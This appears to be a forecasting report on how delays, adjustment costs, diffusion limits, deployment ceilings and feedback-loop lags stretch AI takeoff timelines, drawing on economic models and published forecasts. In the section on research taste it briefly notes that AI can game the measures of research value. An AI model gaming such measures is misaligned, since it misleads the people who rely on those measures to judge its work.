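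This k doesn't stay constant. Suppose software normally supplies half of the growth and AI then triples the speed of software progress, so that the overall pace doubles. Halving software growth then reduces the overall pace from 2 to 1.25 times normal, so k = 1.6. As software comes to dominate growth, k approaches 2.

If the friction affects only the researchers, k is smaller. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiment compute equal importance, so software progress depends on the square root of labour. Halving researchers' productivity therefore slows software progress by a factor of about 1.4. If software supplies half of the growth, overall progress slows by a factor of only 1.2. This is also why she thinks Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast, although overall progress has only doubled. Staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

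### One slow skill in Bodkin's model

The model in *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) shows how much a slowdown in one part of research can matter when the rest continues as before. Bodkin adapted it from the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, with help from Claude Fable 5.2. Research in the model has three steps. Researchers, human or AI, first run small experiments. They then try the best result at full scale, where some of the gain may be lost. Finally, the measured gain has to correspond to something of real value, such as a better or more original AI model.

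Getting from one step to the next takes research taste. Bodkin uses "transfer" for the share of a small-scale gain that survives at full scale and "validity" for how well the measured gain predicts real value. AI can learn to improve transfer because a large run gives quick, clear feedback on whether a small result held up. Learning to improve validity is harder because real value is difficult to measure and AI can game the measures.

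In the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps this rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 for validity. With these rates, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve at the original rate, it arrives in June 2027, close to the July 2027 median Bodkin gives for the AI Futures forecast.

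Counting from the post's publication in November 2026, the wait for TED-AI grows from about 7 months to 27. The one skill improves only a sixth as fast, but the wait grows less than fourfold because transfer still improves at the old rate and computing power keeps growing on a fixed schedule. At about 180% growth a year, researchers have more than five times as much computing power in February 2029 as in June 2027. The slow skill matters so much because better taste speeds up progress, which in turn improves taste. Weakening that feedback is more like lowering b than lowering a.

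The size of the delay depends on the figure of 0.5, which is assumed rather than measured. But the argument for it is plausible, and METR's results are weak evidence against it because they come largely from the kind of well-defined tasks on which Bodkin also expects AI to improve quickly. A forecaster could test the assumption by checking whether AI's ability to judge the real value of research improves more slowly than its benchmark scores.

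### Costs that rise with the speed of growth

Frictions can also depend on how fast something is growing. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a world economy in which AI automates work, the extra output pays for more AI, and investment responds to what AI can do. It includes adjustment costs for computing equipment and other capital. These are the extra costs of expanding quickly, such as paying suppliers to work overtime, training new staff in a hurry or using equipment before the rest of a factory is ready.

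Economists often assume that such costs rise with the square of the growth rate. If a company adds a share i of its existing capital in a year, it then spends

i + (φ/2)·i²

as a share of that capital, where φ sets the size of the friction. The first term buys the equipment and the second is the adjustment cost. Take φ = 1 as an illustration. With a budget of 10% of its capital, the company can grow by 9.5% instead of 10%, so the friction hardly matters. With a budget of 100% it can grow by 73%, and with a budget of 400% by only 200%. The stretch factor thus rises from about 1.05 to 1.4 and then to 2.

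Adjustment costs therefore barely change the early, slow part of a trajectory and mostly slow the fastest part. This makes them hard to estimate from ordinary times, because an economy growing by 2% a year provides little evidence of what it costs to double the stock of chips in six months.

The effect on dates also depends on how far ahead investors look. In its basic version, *GATE* has a single planner who foresees the future and chooses investment for the good of society. Such a planner has a reason to start building early, because rushing later would cost more. Real companies don't know how much AI will be able to do. An optional part of the model includes this uncertainty, which would probably reduce investment, according to the paper. Adjustment costs raise the price of building quickly but don't impose a minimum construction time. Lead times for data centres need a separate term,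 because companies can't always shorten them by paying more.

### Speed limits on diffusion

The slowdowns discussed so far affect how quickly AI improves or how quickly companies build the equipment for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that society will also take a long time to use what AI can do. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new methods, innovation (developing useful products), the decision to adopt those products, and their diffusion through the economy. Based on past technologies such as electricity and the internet, they expect transformative effects to take decades. This is their median expectation, and they give no probabilities.

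Unlike a stretch, a speed limit doesn't scale with the speed of invention. Suppose organisations need at least five years to go from the level of use at milestone A to the level at milestone B. If AI becomes capable enough in one year, the limit makes the transition five times as long. If AI takes four years, the limit adds only one year, and if it takes ten, the limit has no effect. A fixed k taken from a period of slow AI progress would therefore make a fast takeoff in actual use look too short.

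Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, offers a way to test such expectations, though without naming Narayanan and Kapoor. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. She proposes imagining that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. Someone who expects diffusion to take decades can still give a high number, but then has to explain why so many better products would spread so slowly.

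Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't hold back AI companies' own research. METR's finding is evidence against a low limit on the speed of invention, but it provides little evidence about how quickly hospitals or insurers will adopt AI.

Narayanan has answered that automating tasks doesn't necessarily bring faster progress. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefits for users remain unclear. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and so remain a bottleneck. This is a good reason not to convert the share of automated tasks directly into a growth rate. The argument is weaker against METR's estimate, which measures how much the models themselves improve, although only on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover.

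In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct unless there is a future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he denies that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two sides therefore disagree less about adoption than about research. A forecaster who accepts both METR's finding and the slow spread of earlier technologies could leave the date of SAR unchanged and apply the speed limit only to milestones that measure AI use.

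## Ceilings on deployment

Some frictions keep AI out of certain tasks permanently, whereas a limit on the speed of adoption only delays the date when organisations use AI for everything it can do. A forecaster can represent a permanent friction with a ceiling c, the highest share of tasks that organisations can give to AI under that friction.

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. With a ceiling, such a curve is

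f(t) = c / (1 + e^(−6(t/T − 1/2)))

where f(t) is the share of tasks automated after t years and T is the length of the transition. The factor 6 makes the curve rise from about 5% of the ceiling at the start to about 95% of it in year T. Latham-Proença uses the same curve with the ends trimmed, so that automation starts exactly at today's level and reaches the ceiling exactly in year T. His ceiling also counts only the tasks that people still do when takeoff begins.

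With T = 15 years, the milestones arrive in these years:

| Share of tasks automated | No ceiling (c = 1) | Ceiling of 75% (c = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| 80% | 11.0 | never |

Solving the formula for t with and without the ceiling, and subtracting, shows how late each level q arrives:

(T/6) ln((1 − q)/(c − q))

For very low levels this is 2.5 × ln(4/3), or about 0.7 years. The early part of an S-curve is almost exponential, and reducing an exponential by a quarter is the same as delaying it by a fixed time. In the middle of the curve, the ceiling looks more like a slower growth rate. A forecaster who saw 20% in year 5.0 and 50% in year 9.2 would notice that both had taken about 1.23 times as long as expected. A stretch with k = 1.23 fits both milestones and puts 80% in year 13.5, but with the ceiling, deployment never reaches 80%.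 As q approaches c, the lateness grows without bound.

Multiplying the whole curve by c assumes that the friction blocks a quarter of the easy tasks and a quarter of the hard ones, as a licensing law might. If machines can't do the hardest quarter of tasks, automation follows the original curve to 75% in year 10.2 and stops there. The 20% and 50% milestones then arrive on time, like milestone A in the running example, so forecasters can't see the ceiling in the early data.

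### Where ceilings come from

Technical limits are the most obvious source of a ceiling. Coefficient Giving assumes that robots will eventually do most physical work almost as well as people, and concedes that without them takeoff would stop at a fairly low level of automation. In that case, poorer countries could specialise in physical work for export, which would considerably change the post's conclusions about them.

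Regulation can reserve tasks for people, such as the last steps of granting a US residence permit. Machines can also sit idle or be unprofitable when complementary inputs are missing. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access to it than on the capacity to use new knowledge productively. A technology can therefore spread widely without productivity converging across countries, which a forecaster who set the ceiling by counting AI users would miss.

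Customers may also want a person to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. As automation makes people richer, he expects them to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of the product. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, participants bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%.

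The experiment is good evidence about art but weaker evidence about nursing and teaching, to which Imas extends the argument. The spending data are suggestive too. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But rich households might spend less on human teachers if good machine teachers existed.

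If Imas is right, even a fixed ceiling on tasks is too simple. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2%, while its share of spending fell because food became cheap. Automated goods could similarly shrink as a share of spending, leaving the economy more dependent on the human tasks that remain. Latham-Proença mentions this problem and uses a lower ceiling as a rough substitute. He has no estimate of c and says current evidence isn't enough to distinguish 60% from 90% or 100%.

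### The bottleneck limit

A ceiling on the share of work that AI can speed up also limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share f of the work s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the project now takes 1 − f + f/s years. Its speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

As s grows without bound, f/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If AI can help with 75% of the work, making that part ten times faster makes the whole project 3.1 times faster, and making it infinitely fast makes the project only 4 times faster. The last few tasks matter most, since raising f from 95% to 99% raises the limit from 20 to 100.

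The same expression is the minimum gain in Davidson's rule for research, because he assumes plentiful AI output can partly make up for scarce human work, for example by running many simulations to choose a better experiment. The derivation above doesn't include this substitution.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study the same problem for whole economies. They call tasks "weak links" when a surplus of one can't compensate for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and output of everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

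(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), the bottleneck limit. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%.

For a larger example, Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. Their preferred σ of 0.3 raises output by just under 20%. With σ = 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with σ = 0.75 output would more than triple. They base the low value partly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and partly on the share of income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously.

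The figure of just under 20% is also based on the former office workers staying idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled output there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining would take time and some of them would do the new work poorly, so the true figure probably lies between the two, which is still small given infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

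### What weak links do to growth

Historical data give a rough idea of how much a ceiling on deployment could reduce growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Improving machines for a fixed set of tasks raises output less and less, because the other tasks hold it back.

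With σ = 0.1, the lost share falls to 57%. The estimate also depends on having ChatGPT judge when industries automated each of a long list of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their lower bound for how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the case for a large effect.

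Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, including a version with a ceiling, in which people must always do 3% of tasks, and one without, in which machines eventually do all of them. When automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and the two versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Without the ceiling, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model breaks down. With the ceiling, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

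A 97% ceiling therefore hardly matters if a forecaster expects slow automation, but it determines the outcome if they expect fast automation. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that even without a permanent ceiling, growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written in reply, puts it at 30% or more. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030, after which the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy rather than people. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth if such robots arrive, so the dispute is mainly about when they will arrive. The post's best evidence is AI's rapid progress on cognitive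 tasks. It offers much less evidence that physical tasks will follow within a few years.

### The growth endpoint

Latham-Proença's model has a gentler ceiling, which lowers growth without ending it. Growth reaches 18% a year with full automation, 12.1% with a 75% ceiling and 7.7% with a 50% ceiling. These figures come from an interpolation between growth today (g₀ = 2%) and growth under full automation (g_full = 18%):

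g_end + δ = (g₀ + δ)^(1 − c) × (g_full + δ)^c

The depreciation rate δ, the share of machines and buildings that wears out each year, is 5%. For a 75% ceiling, the right-hand side is 7% to the power 0.25 times 23% to the power 0.75, or 17.1%. Subtracting depreciation leaves 12.1%.

Latham-Proença interpolates growth plus depreciation because this is the rate at which the economy builds new capital. While people still have to do some tasks, each additional machine adds less output than the last, but this effect weakens as automation spreads. In his task model, the logarithm of the building rate contains the term −(1 − f) ln x, where f is the automated share and x is capital per effective worker. This term would rise in a straight line with f if x stayed constant. Because x changes during takeoff, the straight line is an approximation, which he fixes at both ends. Each additional 10 percentage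 points of automation then multiplies the building rate by about 1.13. Automating the last quarter of tasks therefore adds slightly more to growth (5.9 points) than automating the first half (5.7 points).

The 18% growth rate comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Their economy invests 56% of its output, gets 50 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital, and loses 10% of its capital to depreciation each year, so it grows at 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. If it invested 25% and depreciation were 5%, equally productive capital would give growth of only 7.5%, nearly the same as under a 50% ceiling in the central scenario. A forecast of low growth therefore doesn't necessarily imply a low ceiling.

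Coefficient Giving discusses a survey in which AI experts expected roughly 5% growth in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. According to the post, these experts allow for bottlenecks, and lowering the ceiling brings the model closer to their view. But the formula produces 5% growth only if the ceiling is about 30%, which is a much stronger claim than saying some jobs will stay human.

The model's output also has no bottleneck limit, because its production function corresponds to σ = 1. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, growth under a permanent 75% ceiling would eventually fall far below 12.1%. Latham-Proença offers the 12.1% figure only for the period he models and says growth may not stay that high afterwards.

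### Delay, takeoff length and ceiling side by side

The same model allows a comparison of the three kinds of friction. The table shows the welfare gap when one input at a time differs from a central case with a 10-year delay, a 15-year takeoff and no ceiling. The gaps are in quadrillions of CG$, Coefficient Giving's unit for valuing benefits.

| Input | Welfare gap at each value |
|---|---|
| Delay | 5 years: 3.71; 10 years: 6.14; 20 years: 7.57 |
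| Takeoff length | 5 years: 9.00; 15 years: 6.14; 30 years: 2.43 |
| Ceiling | 50%: 2.28; 75%: 3.96; 100%: 6.14 |

The welfare gap measures the welfare lost to the delay by 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Latham-Proença compares their incomes with and without the delay and sums the logarithm of the ratio over everyone and over 25 years. Logarithms make a 1% raise count equally for rich and poor. One such raise for one person for one year is worth about CG$500.

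A ceiling shrinks this gap because it leaves less growth for the delay to postpone, but it doesn't make anyone better off. Under the same growth formula, a country that adopts AI without delay but faces a 75% ceiling has, after 25 years, about 40% of the income it would have had with full automation. The table doesn't show this loss because the ceiling lowers both of the paths being compared.

The fixed 25-year window also affects the results. Doubling the delay from 10 to 20 years adds only 23% to the gap, because the window ends when countries with the 20-year delay are five years into their takeoff. They have gained so little by then that never adopting AI would produce almost the same gap. The window also ends before a 30-year takeoff is complete. Over 25 years, the gap is 3.7 times as large for a 5-year takeoff as for a 30-year one, but over 40 years, ignoring population growth, the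 ratio would be about 1.8.

Latham-Proença represents any permanent shortfall in poorer countries' use of AI as a few extra years of delay, though he notes that no delay can reproduce it exactly. Suppose friction lowers a poor country's ceiling from 100% to 75%. In his model, the country eventually gets 10.1 percentage points of extra growth instead of 16, so its income falls further behind by 5.9% a year. With a fixed delay, the gap would settle at a constant ratio. To match the growing gap, a forecaster would have to lengthen the delay by more than four months every year.

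### When a ceiling rises

Latham-Proença holds the ceiling fixed for 25 years but doesn't claim that it will last forever. Whether it lasts depends partly on which work people still do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. He assumes that computers can do every valuable task given enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. People could still teach yoga, for example, without slowing the construction of chip factories, so a ceiling on the share of tasks automated need not limit growth.

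*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model with physical tasks that are easy for people but expensive to automate. If computing power stops growing at some level, high costs alone can keep people in these jobs. If it grows without limit, a lasting ceiling requires at least one essential task that no amount of computing power can automate. The clumsiness of current robots is poor evidence that such a task exists.

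A shortage of training data can also limit automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task generates the data for automating it. If tasks substitute for each other easily and data remain very useful, firms may concentrate on tasks for which they already have plenty of data and leave the others to people. When tasks are weak links, firms have to keep doing all of them, which produces the missing data. Automation then eventually becomes complete, as long as extra data bring diminishing returns. It also becomes complete, however easily tasks substitute, if data from each task can help automate every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

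The final stage is slow, however. If the capital stock doesn't grow, the share of tasks done by humans declines as a power of time. For instance, if this share halves each time the elapsed time doubles, it falls from 20% in year 10 to 10% in year 20, and doesn't reach 5% until year 40. Someone looking at the data in year 20 could easily mistake this slow decline for a ceiling on automation at 90%.

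More data won't remove a legal ban or a customer's wish for a human nurse. But a ban can end suddenly, and keeping it means giving up more benefits as the banned technology improves. For milestones above the ceiling, a temporary ban acts as a delay. In the running example, suppose regulators forbid the uses of AI that separate milestone A from milestone B until year 5. A still arrives in year 2. If companies keep improving their systems and preparing to use them during the ban, B arrives in year 5, two years late, and takeoff lasts three years instead of one. If they stop work until the ban ends, B arrives even later.

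## How a delay inside the feedback loop slows growth

Suppose an AI company discovers a better training method but has to train a new model before the method can improve its AI researchers. If training takes three months, the discoveries the better researchers would have made in that time also come later. This delay is inside the feedback loop because it falls between producing an AI advance and using it to produce the next one.

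Let x be the AI's research ability, and suppose that without any delay it grows at a steady rate r, so x′(t) = r·x(t). If customers get every improvement D years late, they see x(t − D), which still grows at the rate r. But if the company's own research has to rely on the AI of D years ago, the growth equation itself changes:

x′(t) = r·x(t − D)

To find the new growth rate g, try x(t) = e^(gt). The left side becomes g·e^(gt) and the right side r·e^(gt)·e^(−gD). Dividing both by e^(gt) leaves

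g = r·e^(−gD)

As g increases from zero, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls from r, so the two sides are equal at exactly one growth rate, which is below r. With r = 1 per year and no delay, research ability doubles every 8 months. A delay of 3 months lowers g to about 0.82 and lengthens the doubling time to 10 months, while a delay of one year lowers g to about 0.57 and lengthens the doubling time to 15 months.

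Under steady growth, a fixed delay was equivalent to multiplying the level by this same factor, e^(−gD). When the delay affects only the output, users see a one-time reduction by this factor. When the delay is inside the loop, the reduction applies to the ability that produces the next advance, so it lowers the growth rate.

For the running example, take r = 1 and let milestones A and B be the levels that undelayed growth reaches in years 2 and 3. With a one-year delay inside the loop and growth at the new steady rate, A arrives in year 3.5 and B in year 5.3. Takeoff lasts about 1.8 years, exactly as with a stretch factor of k = r/g ≈ 1.76, whereas a delay on the output would have left it at 1 year. (If the delay starts suddenly, growth first drops to 0.37, overshoots to 0.61 a year later and settles near 0.57 during the second year.)

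The stretch factor k is larger when the loop would run faster without the delay. With r = 0.1, a one-year delay lowers the growth rate only to 0.091, so k is about 1.1. With r = 10, it lowers the growth rate to 1.75, so k is 5.7. A forecaster who measures the effect of a delay while progress is slow will therefore underestimate how much the same delay slows a fast takeoff.

### When some of the investment arrives early

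Many delays have no single length. If a company decides to spend more on AI, it can rent some chips next week but may wait years for a power plant. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model this kind of delay in an appendix to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, their review for the research group Epoch AI of whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year or more once AI can replace human workers. In this feedback loop, output pays for more AI workers and machines, which produce more output.

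Let K be the stock of capital, including AI workers, and let each unit of it produce A units of output a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output without delay, capital grows at the rate G = sA. In the delayed version, the investment I that actually takes effect catches up with its target sAK at a rate η:

K′ = I

I′ = η(sAK − I)

After a sudden rise in the target, investment covers half the gap in (ln 2)/η years, and the average delay is 1/η. To find the steady growth rate, set K = e^(gt). Then I = K′ = gK and I′ = g²K. Substituting these into the second equation and dividing by K gives

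g² + ηg − ηG = 0

The positive solution is

g = (η/2)·(√(1 + 4G/η) − 1)

If η = G, this is G·(√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62G. A fixed delay with the same average length would reduce growth to 0.57G. The spread-out delay slows growth less because some of the investment arrives early and soon starts to produce output. The table compares the two delays for an economy that would grow by 30% a year without delay.

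| Average delay | Growth with a fixed delay | Growth with a spread-out delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 3.3 years | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| 5 years | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 10.5% | 13.0% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's calibration seems to contain an error. They put A at 2/3 per year and conclude that investment delays have little effect unless 1/η is much longer than 18 months. But the preceding appendix gives a growth rate of about 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7), where c is the cost in dollars of the hardware that replaces one worker. With their estimate of c = $15,000, A is 1,262/838, or about 1.5 per year. The printed 2/3 is apparently 1/A, measured in years. The delay therefore starts to matter at around 8 months rather than 18.

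The correction affects the result because Erdil and Besiroglu expect delays of a few years. With A = 1.5 and an investment share of 20%, G is 30%, which just meets their definition of explosive growth. A delay of 3.3 years makes η equal to G and lowers growth to about 18.5%. To get back to 30%, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output, or the cost per AI worker would have to fall to about $5,600.

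They conclude that the effect is much smaller than the uncertainty about A and s and is safe to ignore. The comparison is fair because the cost per AI worker depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and a tenfold error in that cost would change G by a factor of five. Ignoring the delay is harder to justify in the borderline case that the paper uses to show that explosive growth is plausible. However, the calculation assumes that hardware never gets cheaper, and falling prices could make up for the delay.

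### Accelerating growth

In both models so far, the growth rate is constant once it settles. With stronger feedback, as in the earlier example x′ = x² (starting from x = 1), growth accelerates and x becomes infinite after one year. A fixed delay inside the loop, however short, prevents x from becoming infinite in finite time.

To prove this, we can write the growth equation as x′(t) = F(x(t − D)), where F is any continuous function, and assume the levels before year 0 are known and bounded. Between year 0 and year D, growth depends only on those past levels, so it is bounded, and bounded growth over D years gives a finite level. Between D and 2D, growth depends only on the levels from the first interval, which are also bounded, so x stays finite again. The same argument works for every later interval, and any date T falls within the first T/D intervals, rounded up. Mathematicians call this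 the method of steps, and Taylor (2019), in *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations*, uses it to rewrite a delay equation as a system of ordinary differential equations.

Growth that stays finite can still be fast. The table shows how a three-month delay affects x′ = x² if x was constant at 1 before the start. Times are in years.

| | Reaches x = 2 | Reaches x = 10 | Reaches x = 100 | Becomes infinite |
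|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Delay of 3 months | 0.73 | 1.61 | 2.13 | never |

After one year, when the undelayed level is infinite, the delayed level is only 2.9. It reaches 47 after two years and more than 4,000 after two and a half. Eventually, the number of digits in x roughly doubles every three months.

The delay lengthens the late stages most. The first doubling takes 45% longer, but going from 10 to 100 takes almost six times as long as it would without the delay. This resembles weaker feedback (a lower exponent b) more than a uniform stretch, so the first doubling is again a poor guide to k.

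### Feedback that doesn't wait

The proof fails if part of the growth depends on the present level. In x′(t) = x(t)² + x(t − D), for example, the delayed term only adds to growth, so x becomes infinite at least as early as it would under x′ = x². *A note on blow-up solutions for a scalar differential equation* (Ishiwata and Nakata, 2022) gives a more general test. If fixing the delayed value at some number leaves an ordinary equation with a solution that reaches infinity in finite time, the equation with the delay also has such a solution.

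AI research probably has some feedback of this sort. A company has to train a new model to benefit from a better training algorithm, but it can use better prompts, better tools or cheaper ways of running a model almost immediately. What matters is how strong the immediate feedback is. Suppose that

x′(t) = x(t)^m · x(t − D)^p

Without a delay, x becomes infinite in finite time whenever m + p > 1. With a fixed delay, the second factor is bounded within each interval, so x can become infinite in finite time only if m > 1. This means that improvements that take effect immediately would have to produce accelerating growth without retraining.

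A spread-out delay does much less to prevent x from becoming infinite. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies the same equation with x(t − D) replaced by a weighted total of all past levels, in which the weights decline exponentially with age. In this version, x becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if m + p > 1, the same condition as with no delay. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) had already proved that x becomes infinite at a finite date when m = 0 and p > 1, however slowly the weights decline, so this would happen even with an average delay of ten years.

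This happens because a small part of each advance feeds back almost at once. When x is growing fast enough, that part outweighs everything older. *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations* (Appleby and Patterson, 2017) shows that the same holds for many other patterns of weights. If growth depends on past levels raised to a power above 1, x becomes infinite as long as some output feeds back immediately, however small that share is. But by the paper's test, a spread-out delay does stop x from becoming infinite in borderline cases such as F(x) = x(log x)², where x only just becomes infinite without a delay.

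Erdil and Besiroglu's investment delay has this exponential form. In their model with the delay, output rises in proportion to capital, so growth settles at a steady rate. Their review also considers increasing returns, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output and, without a delay, output becomes infinite in finite time. If output rises more than proportionally with capital, Appleby and Patterson's result implies that the investment delay postpones the infinity but does not prevent it.

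A forecaster therefore needs to know the shortest possible delay as well as the average. If no advance can speed up research in less than a month, the interval-by-interval proof works with one-month intervals, even if most advances take years to have that effect. A legally required waiting period could set such a minimum, provided it covered every way an advance can speed up research.

### Training runs that get shorter

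The minimum also has to stay in place as AI improves. If the first research cycle takes 3 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles fit into 6 months. The proof then no longer works, because the intervals it relies on never extend past 6 months.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines a delay that could shrink in this way, the time needed to train a new model. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI has taken over AI research and keeps speeding up software progress without needing more chips. When the paper was published, training a leading model took about three months. Retraining would slow the explosion, but a company can also use better algorithms to train an equally good model in less time.

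In Forethought's median case without retraining, software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it does by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten training instead of making the model smarter. The pace then doubles after about six software doublings instead of five.

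This fits the earlier growth equation x′ = a·x^(1+b). If the growth rate a·x^b doubles after every N doublings of x, then b = 1/N, and x becomes infinite at time 1/(ab) = N/a. Raising N from 5 to 6 therefore makes the explosion take 20% longer, which matches Forethought's estimate. If the pace would have doubled after one software doubling without retraining, then retraining raises N from 1 to 2 and the explosion takes twice as long, though progress still accelerates in both cases.

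The delay matters more if automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought's spreadsheet model starts with fully automated AI research and a 100-day training run. With N = 3, software becomes infinitely good after 5 months if retraining is left out of the model and after 16 months if it is included. The slowdown is also a little over threefold for other values of N. Starting with a 30-day run reduces it to between 2 and 2.5 times.

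These larger figures overstate the effect of the delay itself, because the version with retraining uses half of its computing power for training, whereas the version without it uses everything for research. But both calculations assume that a company can finish a training run in half the time by running more of it in parallel. If it can't, retraining would slow the explosion by more than Forethought estimates. The model also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, which could allow a very fast takeoff even with long training runs.

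### Lead times that grow with scale

The finding by Epoch AI that larger computing projects have longer lead times rests on these estimates from 2025:

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
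| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time grows by four to five years as investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases. Epoch rounds this to one extra year per tenfold increase.

It then applies the estimate to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it by a factor of 2.2 each year. A trillion-dollar cluster is about 67 times as large, or 1.8 tenfold increases. At that pace, OpenAI would reach this size in 5.3 years, around 2030. Epoch thinks longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

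Epoch says that the lead times accumulate but doesn't give a formula. One rule that produces roughly the right date is to make each year of the original trend take 1 + n years, where n is the number of tenfold increases in computing power so far. Since n rises steadily from 0 to 1.8, each year of the trend takes about 1.9 years on average, and 5.3 years become 10.2. By the end, computing power grows by only about 30% a year instead of 120%. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay the date by only 1.8 years, to about 2032.

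The gap between 2032 and 2035 depends on whether the lead time is inside the feedback loop. If companies start each project on the original schedule, without waiting to see what the last one earns, each level of computing power is delayed only by its own extra lead time, which gives 2032. If investors wait for one project to open and make money before they pay for the next, each lead time also delays all later projects, which gives 2035. Epoch expects investors to wait, because a thousandfold expansion would be ruinously expensive if the returns disappointed. It thinks they will more probably expand about tenfold at a time and check the results after each step.

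This is plausible for projects that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but waiting is partly a choice. Investors could commit earlier if benchmarks became better at predicting revenue, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Lead times also vary a lot. Colossus, xAI's data centre, was built in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Epoch considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, which would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to about 2032 under the same accumulating rule. Epoch still expects a slowdown, but it is much less sure how large the slowdown will be.

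A slowdown in building would also take time to affect AI. Epoch's estimate is for a company's total computing power, and a company can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of that total. In 2025, Epoch thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one or two years.

The rapid growth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 is only weak evidence against Epoch's forecast of a slowdown. One company can grow faster than the industry by taking customers and chips from its competitors. Epoch's lead times also imply that companies made plans in 2023 or 2024 for many of the very large data centres that open in 2026. If investors became more cautious in 2025, spending on projects of that size might not reflect it until 2027 or 2028.

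## Waiting periods, pauses and compute caps in one takeoff model

In late 2026, several people inside and outside AI companies proposed deliberately adding delays to the companies' research, and forecasters used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much later the model's milestones would arrive. A waiting period keeps a new model out of AI research for a set number of days, while a pause is a one-time halt to some activity. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. A capability freeze bars all models above a certain capability level from AI research.

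### Amodei's case for waiting periods

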